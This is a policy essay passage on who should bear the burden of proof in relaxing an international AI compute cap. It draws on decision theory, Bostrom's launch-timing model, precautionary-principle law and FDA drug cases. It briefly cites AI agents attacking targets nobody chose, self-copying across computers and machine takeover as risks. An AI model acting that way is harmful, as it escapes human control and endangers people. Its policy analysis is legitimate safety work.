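Kaplow mainly examines how a standard of proof changes what people do before they reach a tribunal. When a court punishes past acts, a lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones, because innocent people fear a mistaken verdict. Kaplow found that the best standard in these cases has almost nothing to do with whether guilt is more likely than not. When a tribunal decides whether to permit a future act, the best standard depends on likelihood, harm and benefit, much as in the formula above.

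A request to raise the cap has features of both. Kaplow notes that the prospect of refusal affects investment long before anyone applies, as when a company decides whether to develop a drug. A laboratory has little reason to spend the cap years on safety research if it expects to fail the panel's standard whatever it does, or if it expects to pass easily. The parties might therefore choose a standard somewhat different from q* if it led laboratories to do much more safety work. For such mixed cases, Kaplow recommends adding the effects on earlier behavior to those of the permission itself.

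Incentives can also affect who should carry the burden, sometimes in unexpected ways. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, found that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. If the dispute were over whether a laboratory had followed its safety procedures, this would favor making the objectors prove that it had not. Hay and Spier, using simpler assumptions, found that who carried the burden made no difference to how much care people took. Neither result is a strong guide to the cap, because the main question there is how a future system will behave.

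### The value of waiting

The threshold formula treats the decision as final, but keeping the cap is easier to reverse than a catastrophe.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this asymmetry for wild land that could not be restored once developed. If people may later learn more about the value of preserving the land, leaving it alone for now has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument does not assume that people dislike risk.

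Suppose again that B = 1 and L = 99, and that each year of delay loses 5 percent of B, or 0.05. The third state's system has passed the stricter test, so the danger is 0.6 percent, and raising the cap now is better than never raising it. But suppose a new test will be ready in a year, and will pass every safe system and catch nine in ten of the unsafe systems that got through the first test. Waiting for it gives up about 0.05 and avoids an expected loss of about 0.5. The parties should wait, although the danger is already below the threshold.

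A state that cites the 0.6 percent figure to demand a higher cap has shown only that raising the cap now is better than never raising it. Objectors can accept the state's figures and still ask to wait another year.

A year's delay is worthwhile only if the parties expect to learn or fix something during it. Without new evidence or safety research, they will face the same choice at the end and will have lost a year's benefits. The OECD treats uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as conditions for quasi-option value. An objector who asks for delay should therefore be able to say what the parties could learn or fix in that time.

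Keeping the cap can also have irreversible effects, because people may die of diseases that AI would have cured. A cap that the parties could lift in theory may be hard to lift in practice, as it would be under the MIRI draft. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues that a tightly enforced global ban is especially likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. At each review, the people in charge might find a reason to wait longer. Waiting has less option value if the parties are unlikely ever to lift the cap.

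### When another year stops being worthwhile

Lowering the danger turns some losses of L into gains of B, so each unit of probability removed is worth B + L. Another year of restriction is therefore worthwhile if

(fall in q over the year) × (B + L) > (one year's lost benefit) × (chance that development is safe).

With the same numbers, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger by at least 0.05 percentage points. A drop from 0.6 to 0.5 percent would be enough, but a drop to 0.58 percent would not. Delay could even increase the danger. Bostrom notes that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends.

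Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to the launch of superintelligence, a far bigger step than a tenfold rise in a compute cap. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everybody at once. Under these assumptions, launching now is better than never launching as long as the chance of failure is below 97 percent.

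This is the threshold formula with different numbers. A failure takes 40 years from each person's life and a success adds 1,360, so the threshold, B / (B + L), is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to about 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

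t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where p₀ is the initial chance of catastrophe, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 2.5 percent and about 0.07 percent. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For an initial danger of 50 percent, the formula gives these results.

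| Fall in danger each year, as a share of what remains | Best delay | Danger at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the delay, as does an aversion to gambling with one's life. Expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it.

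In another version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If that assumption is right, a cap set far below the dangerous level provides safety but has a serious drawback, because it delays the most productive period of safety research. Amodei's remark that a pause in 2023 would have come too early rests on a similar judgment.

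When Bostrom includes safety tests in the model, the best plan has no fixed launch date. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. A relaxation condition based on evidence has the same advantage over a cap that expires after a set number of years.

Haggstrom's critical reply, *Full speed ahead*, called the position accelerationist and "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that a society shouldn't decide on this basis. A defender replied that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to foreigners, let alone to people who might live in future millennia.

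The result depends most on whom we count. If L includes all the people who would never be born after an extinction, it could be thousands of times larger, and the acceptable danger could fall from 97 percent to a small fraction of 1 percent. Needless restriction would then matter much less by comparison, unless it also threatened humanity's survival.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In this model, humanity should stop waiting when another year's proportional improvement in the odds of a safe launch no longer exceeds that year's risk of some other catastrophe. Binder called any estimate of how much risk it is best to accept very speculative, but was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

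*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gave two reasons why faster technological progress might make an eventual catastrophe less likely. Civilization would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. A later version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), adds that technology can bring safety solutions sooner. It criticizes earlier models for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, and argues that if some dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero.

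The 2024 result concerns progress that speeds up across all sectors together. A compute cap slows one technology while others, including dangerous ones, continue, so the result doesn't show that a cap would increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for cases in which acceleration itself adds to the danger. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the later version, running risky experiments sooner doesn't by itself change the total risk. But faster growth increases the risk from these experiments if doubling their rate more than doubles the danger per year. If AI development is like that, the parties would have a reason to raise a cap in small steps once they decide to raise it.

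### Can anyone know these numbers?

One objection is that nobody can know q, L or B. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but no such records exist for superintelligence. An estimate of 0.6 percent may look like a measurement when it mostly reflects the prior somebody chose. Bostrom advised readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers.

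The best reply is that states make these judgments even if they don't write them down. A panel that demands "compelling evidence" is still weighing one error against the other, and a party that suspects the panel of bias can't check how it did so. Kaplow accepts that finding the best standard takes a daunting amount of information, but notes that applying the "more likely than not" rule properly takes much the same information. That rule also doesn't account for how bad each error is.

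Rough numbers can also be enough to settle the decision. Suppose the parties agree only that wrongful relaxation is between 50 and 200 times as bad as needless restriction. Their thresholds, meaning the probability of danger above which each would keep the cap, then range from about 2 percent down to 0.5 percent. If the panel puts the danger at 5 percent, all of them should keep the cap, and if it puts it at 0.1 percent, all should raise it. They would disagree only if the estimate fell between their thresholds, at 0.6 percent for example.

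This reply works less well as the ranges widen. If one government accepts Bostrom's 97 percent and another insists on 1 percent, they will dispute almost any estimate, as well as whose lives to count. They can use the calculation to identify their disagreements but not to settle them. In that situation, some governments would rather abandon expected values and turn to precaution.

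## What the precautionary principle says about the burden

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may, or must, guard against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. Some versions also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing, but the best-known one doesn't mention the burden. People on both sides of the AI debate tend to assume that the principle puts the burden there.

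### Versions that shift the burden and versions that don't

Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. If the same rule covered AI, a government could not reject a compute cap merely because nobody had proved that large training runs are dangerous. It could still object that the cap would cost too much or wouldn't work. Principle 15 also does not help a review panel when the evidence is unclear. By year six in the running case, the cap has long been in force, so nobody is postponing it, and the third state and its opponents could all accept Principle 15 in full.

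Ten years earlier, the UN General Assembly had gone further in the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a non-binding resolution. It requires an exhaustive examination before any activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature. The proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and the activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. A state that expected large medical benefits from a bigger model might pass the benefits test even with a 70 percent chance of safety, but it could not show full understanding, since nobody fully understands even existing models.

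In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a statement that campaigners still quote. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precaution is right even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement sets no standard of proof, so a panel that applied it to the 70 percent estimate would not know how sure the proponent had to make it.

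Even under these strong versions, the objectors have something to show. The World Charter applies only to activities "likely to pose a significant risk", and the Wingspread Statement only to those that raise threats of harm. If the parties dispute whether a tenfold larger training run meets either condition, somebody has to bring evidence that it does before the proponent has to prove anything.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, who sorted the principle's many formulations in 2002, described one that is stricter than Rio's but short of a ban. A proponent who can't show that an activity is free of appreciable risk may go ahead, but must use the best available technology to reduce the risk. Under a rule like that, if the third state failed to persuade the panel, it could still go ahead but would have to add some expensive safeguards.

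The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) has the most detail on how restrictions should end. Officials may invoke the principle only after a scientific evaluation has identified potentially dangerous effects but could not determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures must be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and stay open to review as the science develops. The measures are provisional but have no expiry date, and they last as long as the data are inconclusive and the authorities consider the risk too high to impose on society.

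A cap on these terms stays in place by default, possibly for decades, even though it is called provisional. The third state could get it lifted by supplying better data or by persuading governments to accept the risk on the data they have. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility", so lifting the cap does not strictly require scientific consensus.

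The European Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. European law already treats drugs, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Officials may shift the burden to a producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), reported that most experts do not think the principle calls for bans or for reversing the burden of proof.

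### What courts have required

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting a 1975 river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but did not necessarily reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river they share. It argued that the treaty's precautionary approach either reversed the burden or placed it equally on both states, although the treaty did not mention a reversed burden. The court rejected both arguments and held that whichever state asserts a fact must establish it, whether that state brought the case or is defending it. The judges did expect Uruguay to cooperate by providing any evidence it held that could help them.

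Cançado Trindade complained in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* that the Court had chosen not to dwell on principles of environmental law that both states had invoked. But negotiators have to plan for the majority's view. If they praised precaution in an AI agreement's preamble but didn't assign the burden of proof in its articles, the agreement would probably not place that burden on whoever wants to relax the restrictions. The parties would be left with the maxim that whoever makes a claim must prove it, which either side can use against the other.

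Dissenting in New Zealand's 1995 case over French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry argued that the burden of proof should shift to the party creating a threat, because that party may hold most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI, applies this reasoning to AI developers, saying they should fully understand the threat from their products before marketing them.

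This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but a weaker one for ruling against them when they have produced all they have and the panel is still at 70 percent, because by then they are not hiding anything. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also sets out a milder reading, under which the principle justifies restrictions but does not require them. That reading could help a state defend its own AI restrictions against claims under international economic law, but it would not oblige other states to keep a cap they wanted to lift.

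European judges have had to decide how much evidence a precautionary restriction needs. In December 1998 the EU's Council banned four antibiotics that farmers were adding to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs. Nobody had proved the link. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had looked at one of the four, virginiamycin, and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

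The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Council did not have to prove that the risk was real, but it could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk or on "mere conjecture" (Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). It needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. It could overrule its own scientific committee, provided it gave reasons of a comparable scientific level. The court's press release stressed that the decision to ban a product belongs to the politically responsible authority, not to scientists (reprinted in Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

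States defending an AI cap under the Pfizer test would need more than speculation about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might do. Experiments on smaller models, or records of incidents like the swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen, might be enough. The states would not need to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, or anything close to it.

The same court has been much stricter with companies that want to sell dangerous products. In *Du Pont de Nemours v Commission* (2013), a case about the pesticide flusilazole, the General Court restated the rules. The company must demonstrate that its substance meets the legal requirements. Solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about safety is enough to justify a refusal, even if the science is unsettled. Before approving a problematic substance for limited uses, officials must establish "beyond any reasonable doubt"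 that the limits will make its use acceptable. In 2007 the court had used this reasoning to strike down the approval of the weedkiller paraquat, after studies in Guatemala and France found workers exposed to more of it than the rules allowed.

But the General Court also held that authorities may not require proof that no risk exists before they relax a preventive measure, because science generally cannot provide such proof. Read literally, an AI treaty that kept its cap "until development is proved safe" would fail this test. Aguirre's guarantee would pass, because it is a stated probability with a reason to believe it.

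### The objection that precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the one they seem to recommend. If governments must refuse anything that might do serious harm until someone proves it harmless, they must refuse restrictions too, because restrictions might also do serious harm. For example, a regulator who holds back a new drug protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease.

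Keeping an AI cap has similar dangers. It delays cures and risks the sudden advance that Bostrom thinks could follow a pause. A government might also train a larger model in secret, with fewer safeguards than it would use openly. A panel that required proof that each option was harmless would have to reject both raising the cap and keeping it.

Keeping a treaty restriction in place is an activity, and the governments enforcing it are its proponents, although someone might argue that it has none. The treaty lasts only because inspectors visit data centres and governments punish violations, and these actions can go wrong.

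Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind and weigh losses more heavily than missed benefits. With AI, these habits could lead people to give too much or too little weight to the risk of a machine takeover, which is easier to picture than a statistical cancer death but also easier to dismiss as science fiction.

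The objection defeats any rule that treats all possible harms alike. But the harms of lifting the cap may differ in kind from the harms of keeping it, and defenders of precaution have tried several ways to distinguish them.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein suggested confining the principle to catastrophic and irreversible harms. Governments should spend extra to avoid these, but should still consider how likely they are and what the precautions cost. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about the value of waiting, which they applied to wild land. It avoids the paralysis, but it no longer gives either side a burden of proof. It gives extra weight to the irreversible harms that might follow from lifting restrictions, but also to those that might follow from keeping them, such as deaths from disease.

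The philosopher Stephen Gardiner kept more of the original principle. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under conditions borrowed from John Rawls. The rule applies when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can secure by playing safe, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing any other option. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

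Many governments would say they have no reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may be content with life under the cap, but someone with a fatal illness has no acceptable minimum. Maximin also favors the cap only if the cap works. If a secret project could end as badly as an open one, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Gardiner's defence therefore depends on how well the treaty's inspections work.

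Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) proposes a consistency test. Anyone applying the principle must first specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution follows. The precaution fails the test if the same specification would also rule it out. Among precautions that pass, Steel would choose the least costly.

Suppose the negotiators count only human extinction by a mechanism that scientists find credible. Many researchers think a runaway AI qualifies. Delayed cures do not, however many people die waiting, so the cap passes unless it could itself cause extinction by an equally credible mechanism. If the negotiators instead count any harm that kills a million people, delayed cures probably qualify too, and the cap fails. Steel's test escapes Sunstein's objection, but the outcome depends on the level of harm the negotiators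 choose, and governments that disagree about how much worse one error is than the other will disagree about that level too.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) made a mathematical case for precaution in a paper on genetically modified crops. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for recoverable losses but fails for ruin, a loss from which nobody recovers. If each exposure brings ruin with probability p, the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n, which falls toward zero as n grows, however small p is. They would therefore require the proponent to show with near-certainty that an activity is safe, but only where harm could be irreversible and spread through a whole system. They thought modified crops met this description but nuclear power stations did not, because the damage from an accident stays local.

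An AI that could copy itself across the world's computers is a better candidate for the precautionary principle than a crop. Suppose a review panel keeps to the 1 percent threshold and approves ten requests, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is nearly 10 percent, and after a hundred approvals it would be 63 percent. A standard that looks strict for one decision may be far too lax for a long series, and a panel that considers each request separately could miss this.

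The conclusion depends on the danger staying at a similar level. If lessons from each step halve the risk of the next, a series that starts at 1 percent has a total risk that stays below 2 percent, however long it continues. Risk can also accumulate under the cap. If covert projects bring a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the risk over twenty years is about 9.5 percent. So the ruin argument counts against any course that keeps running the same risk, including a cap that covert projects evade.

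### The proactionary principle

The transhumanist philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. It starts from people's freedom to innovate, which More considers critical to humanity, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction. They should judge risks by the available science, not popular perception. They should also count the opportunities lost to a restriction, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. More pointed out that few people understood the most useful inventions well when they first appeared. The World Charter's test of full understanding would have stopped many of those inventions.

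In the running case, More's proactionary principle would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the cap. This corrects a fault in the Wingspread Statement, under which those who object to lifting the cap never have to mention what is lost by keeping it. More also asked decision-makers to treat natural and technological risks alike, so that a death from cancer counts as much as a death caused by AI, and to revisit their decisions as conditions change.

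But freedom to experiment is most valuable where people can see a mistake and correct it, and a society that learns by trial and error has to survive its errors. More's advice to give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones partly allows for this. A government that followed it might well adopt the same cap as a cautious neighbor. The two would disagree at the review, when the evidence was unclear and the decision had to go against one side.

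### Whether a reason to impose a limit is a reason to keep it

Most of these texts deal with a government's first decision to act, when it knows little and harm may occur before anyone can prove the risk. By year six, the parties have test results, six years of safety research, and perhaps incidents. Only part of the original argument still applies then without new support.

A dangerous model that would spread beyond recall in the first year of a cap would also do so in the sixth, so irreversibility remains a reason for a high standard of proof as long as the panel finds that danger credible. The argument from ignorance can expire, because Gardiner's conditions for maximin include the absence of reliable probabilities. Maximin therefore applies only until the parties have an estimate they all trust, however old the cap is by then.

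It also matters why states still lack evidence. The European Commission said that research must continue while a precautionary measure lasts. In discussing provisional measures under trade law, it added that governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities as an excuse for excessive delays. States that refuse to fund or permit safety tests, and then cite the lack of results as a reason to keep restrictions, are using the principle to avoid the review it requires. States have a stronger case if researchers have tried hard and the results are inconclusive.

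Courts cannot easily update restrictions for the parties as evidence changes. The General Court judges a measure by the facts available when officials adopted it and disregards later evidence. A ruling that a cap was justified in year one would therefore not settle whether it was still justified in year six. The Council called its antibiotic ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. It never lifted the ban, and since 2006 the EU has prohibited the use of any antibiotic as a growth promoter.

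The EU has relaxed other precautionary rules, though, and one case shows who carried the burden of proof. To guard against mad cow disease and related brain diseases, the EU had required farmers to cull whole herds of sheep and goats. The Commission loosened the rules in June 2008. According to Agence Europe's *Encephalopathy decision goes against France* (2013), new data had shown no link between scrapie, a related disease found in sheep, and mad cow disease, which can infect people, and a new test suggested that mad cow disease was very unlikely in sheep and goats. France argued that too much was still uncertain and went to court.

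To keep the restriction, France had to bring evidence strong enough to make the Commission's assessment of the facts implausible. The General Court ruled against it in 2011 because the evidence suggested that the remaining risk was very low, and the Court of Justice rejected its appeal in 2013. But in October 2008 a judge had suspended the relaxation until the final judgment (*Commission Decision of 24 September 2009*), which kept the looser rules on hold for almost three years.

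## Drug approval as a model for putting the burden on the applicant

Drug law bans every new medicine until its maker has proved the case for selling it. The United States has worked this way since 1938, and people who want governments to license advanced AI often point to the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### How drug makers came to carry the burden

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, many of them children. Its maker had not tested it for safety and had no legal duty to do so. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they could sell it. But according to the FDA's own history, approval was automatic if officials did not act on an application within 60 days. The manufacturer carried the burden of proof, but because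 the default was approval, a drug could go on sale before officials had finished reviewing its application.

The 1938 law also exempted drugs that doctors were using for research, and nobody supervised that research. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes what this exemption allowed in the case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of European babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate. But 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients. Ten babies whose mothers had taken these tablets early in pregnancy were born with deformities. The law did not require the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

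Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get permission before testing it on people. The amendments also effectively repealed automatic approval after 60 days, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas noted in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Manufacturers had borne the burden of proof since 1938, but an undecided application kept a drug off the market only after the 1962 change.

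### A ban with staged exceptions

American law forbids companies to ship an unapproved drug across state lines. FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains that an application to test a drug in humans is technically a request for an exemption from this rule, so that the company can send the drug to the doctors running its trials. The company submits its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the human tests, and it may start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. It therefore doesn't need explicit approval to begin a small supervised test, but it does need approval to sell the drug.

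The human tests usually have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A company moves to the next phase only if the last one went well enough, and most candidates fail along the way. By the 1970s, fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human trials became products, according to Grabowski and colleagues.

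The company then applies to sell the drug. It must offer "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. This standard describes the kind of study required and leaves the degree of confidence to expert judgment. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for its decisions, now usually about ten months after it accepts an ordinary application. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market, but the company knows when to expect an answer. The AI proposals that keep a cap in place by default include no such date for a decision.

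The exemption for testing is the part of drug law that the cap in the running case most obviously lacks. A drug company can gather evidence about a product it may not sell because the law lets it give the product to a few people first. The third state has no similar way to gather evidence. To copy drug law, the parties would have to let somebody train a 10^25 model under supervision, with limits on who could use it, before anyone decided whether to raise the cap for everybody. The MIRI draft could accommodate something similar, since its technical body may let exempt projects exceed the cap under supervision, but the draft does not connect those projects to any later decision about the cap.

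### One trial or two

From the 1960s, the FDA generally asked for two convincing trials. On 18 February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one would normally be enough. *One and Done*, a note on the change by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the new default as a single well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence.

Drug trials are conventionally designed to give an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing and an effective one about an 80 percent chance. If the trials' errors are independent, requiring a second trial cuts the share of ineffective drugs that pass from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600, but it also cuts the share of effective drugs that pass from about 80 percent to 64 percent. The second trial also adds years and expense.

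In practice, the FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than this. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and many recent drugs reached the market that way, as BioPharma Dive reported. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) made a similar point by comparing the agency's leaders to the Molière character who is thrilled to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials were more worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy than about the policy itself.

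This history is a warning to negotiators that the meaning of a vague standard can change while its wording stays the same. The words "substantial evidence" have been in the law since 1962, but the usual requirement has gone from two trials to one. The FDA answers to one Congress, which can correct it, whereas a treaty body that slowly reinterpreted "compelling evidence" would answer to governments that disagreed about whether they wanted the change.

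### Makena: twelve years from approval to withdrawal

In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early, on the condition that the company complete a second trial to confirm its benefit. In the first trial, with 463 women, 37 percent of those who received the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on placebo. The trial had not shown that their babies were healthier, but the FDA used its accelerated pathway, which accepts a result that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

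The second trial ran from 2009 to 2018 and enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. This time 23 percent of the women on Makena delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 22 percent of those on placebo. In the Makena group, 5.4 percent of the newborns died or were seriously ill, compared with 5.2 percent in the placebo group, according to FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER)*.

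The company announced these results in March 2019, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years. In October 2019, an advisory panel voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which the agency granted in August 2021 and held in October 2022. The agency withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023). Until then, every manufacturer in this position had given in once the agency made its intentions clear. Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced out a drug it had approved on promising early data.

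Once the FDA approved Makena in 2011, the drug stayed on the market by default, and the agency had to give notice, state its grounds and offer a hearing before it could change that. Delay, which had kept the drug off the market before approval, now kept it on, so the manufacturer no longer had any reason to hurry.

The burden of proof changed less than the default did, and the hearing shows why the exact wording matters. According to *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), all 15 panel members agreed that the second trial had not verified the benefit, and even Covis, which owned the drug by then, accepted this. On whether the evidence as a whole showed that Makena worked, 13 voted no, one voted yes and one abstained. The member who abstained said that nobody could say the drug was ineffective either. Another, who voted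 no, said "We just don't know" and thought the two trials had put doctors back where they were before anyone studied the drug.

That uncertainty was enough for Covis to lose. FDA regulations allow withdrawal if a drug "is not shown to be safe or effective", so the company still needed evidence that Makena was safe and effective. The statute instead refers to evidence that the product "is not safe or effective". If that had been the only ground, and officials had read it literally, they would have had to prove that Makena didn't work, which several panel members doubted anyone could do. But the agency could also withdraw approval just because the required trial had failed. An AI agreement could include the same kind of clause. The parties might raise the cap on condition that a specified test succeeds by a specified date, and lower it again if the test fails, without anyone having to prove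 that the larger models are dangerous.

Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to a group of high-risk women while it ran a third trial. FDA staff replied that the trial could not be done in the United States while the drug was on sale, because few patients would risk getting a placebo when they could ask a doctor for the drug. The staff expected a new trial to take at least another decade. One panel member feared the opposite, that withdrawal would make patients reluctant to take part. But the second trial had trouble recruiting American women after the drug was approved, which supports the agency's view.

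Relaxing a restriction can therefore remove the means of finding out whether the change was a mistake. If the parties raise the cap to 10^25 for everyone at once, no countries will remain under the old limit for comparison. The parties may also find it hard to enforce a return to the old limit, because copies of a model don't get used up as a drug's remaining stock does. When Makena's approval ended, pharmacies and clinics still held some of the drug, but that supply could only shrink.

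### Clozapine: ending a safeguard while the danger remains

The FDA removed a restriction on clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, without anyone showing that its main danger had gone away. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a sharp drop in a type of white blood cell that can lead to fatal infections. Under a program the agency approved in 2015, doctors had to register and report their patients' blood counts, and pharmacies had to check the records before dispensing the drug. Patients and caregivers complained that this sometimes kept people from getting it.

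The agency reviewed 20 years of data with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the agency's own monitoring network. It asked whether the risk had changed since clozapine's approval in 1989, whether doctors understood it better, and how many were monitoring their patients. The risk was still greatest in the early months of treatment and never fell to zero. But doctors knew much more about it than in 1989, and the need for blood tests had become part of medical training and health systems' practice.

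On 19 November 2024, two FDA advisory committees jointly considered whether the reporting rules and the compulsory education of doctors were "necessary to ensure safe use". They voted 14 to 1 that each was unnecessary, according to Healio (2024). The FDA announced in February 2025 that it would end the program, after what Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) called a long and determined advocacy effort. The program ended on 13 June 2025, less than seven months after the vote and about ten years after it began. The FDA (2025) still recommends the blood tests, and the drug's label still carries the agency's strongest warning.

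The committees were deciding whether the program was still needed, so members who wanted to keep it had to find a reason. If the agency had asked whether anyone had proved that ending the program was safe, the vote might have been much closer. The agency also gathered most of the evidence itself, so no manufacturer had to make the case. This suited the dispute, because patients wanted the change but could not have paid for the studies.

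The parties to an AI agreement could likewise relax a safeguard because people had become better at managing a danger that remained. Finke's preparedness condition allows for this, unlike a condition based only on the models. But the clozapine review had two decades of records from people taking the drug, and a panel would have no comparable records for larger models if training them were banned.

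### What the two errors have cost

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how the 1962 amendments had affected consumers. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. He put their losses at $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million more from weaker competition. The net loss was similar to a 5 to 10 percent tax on every prescription, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

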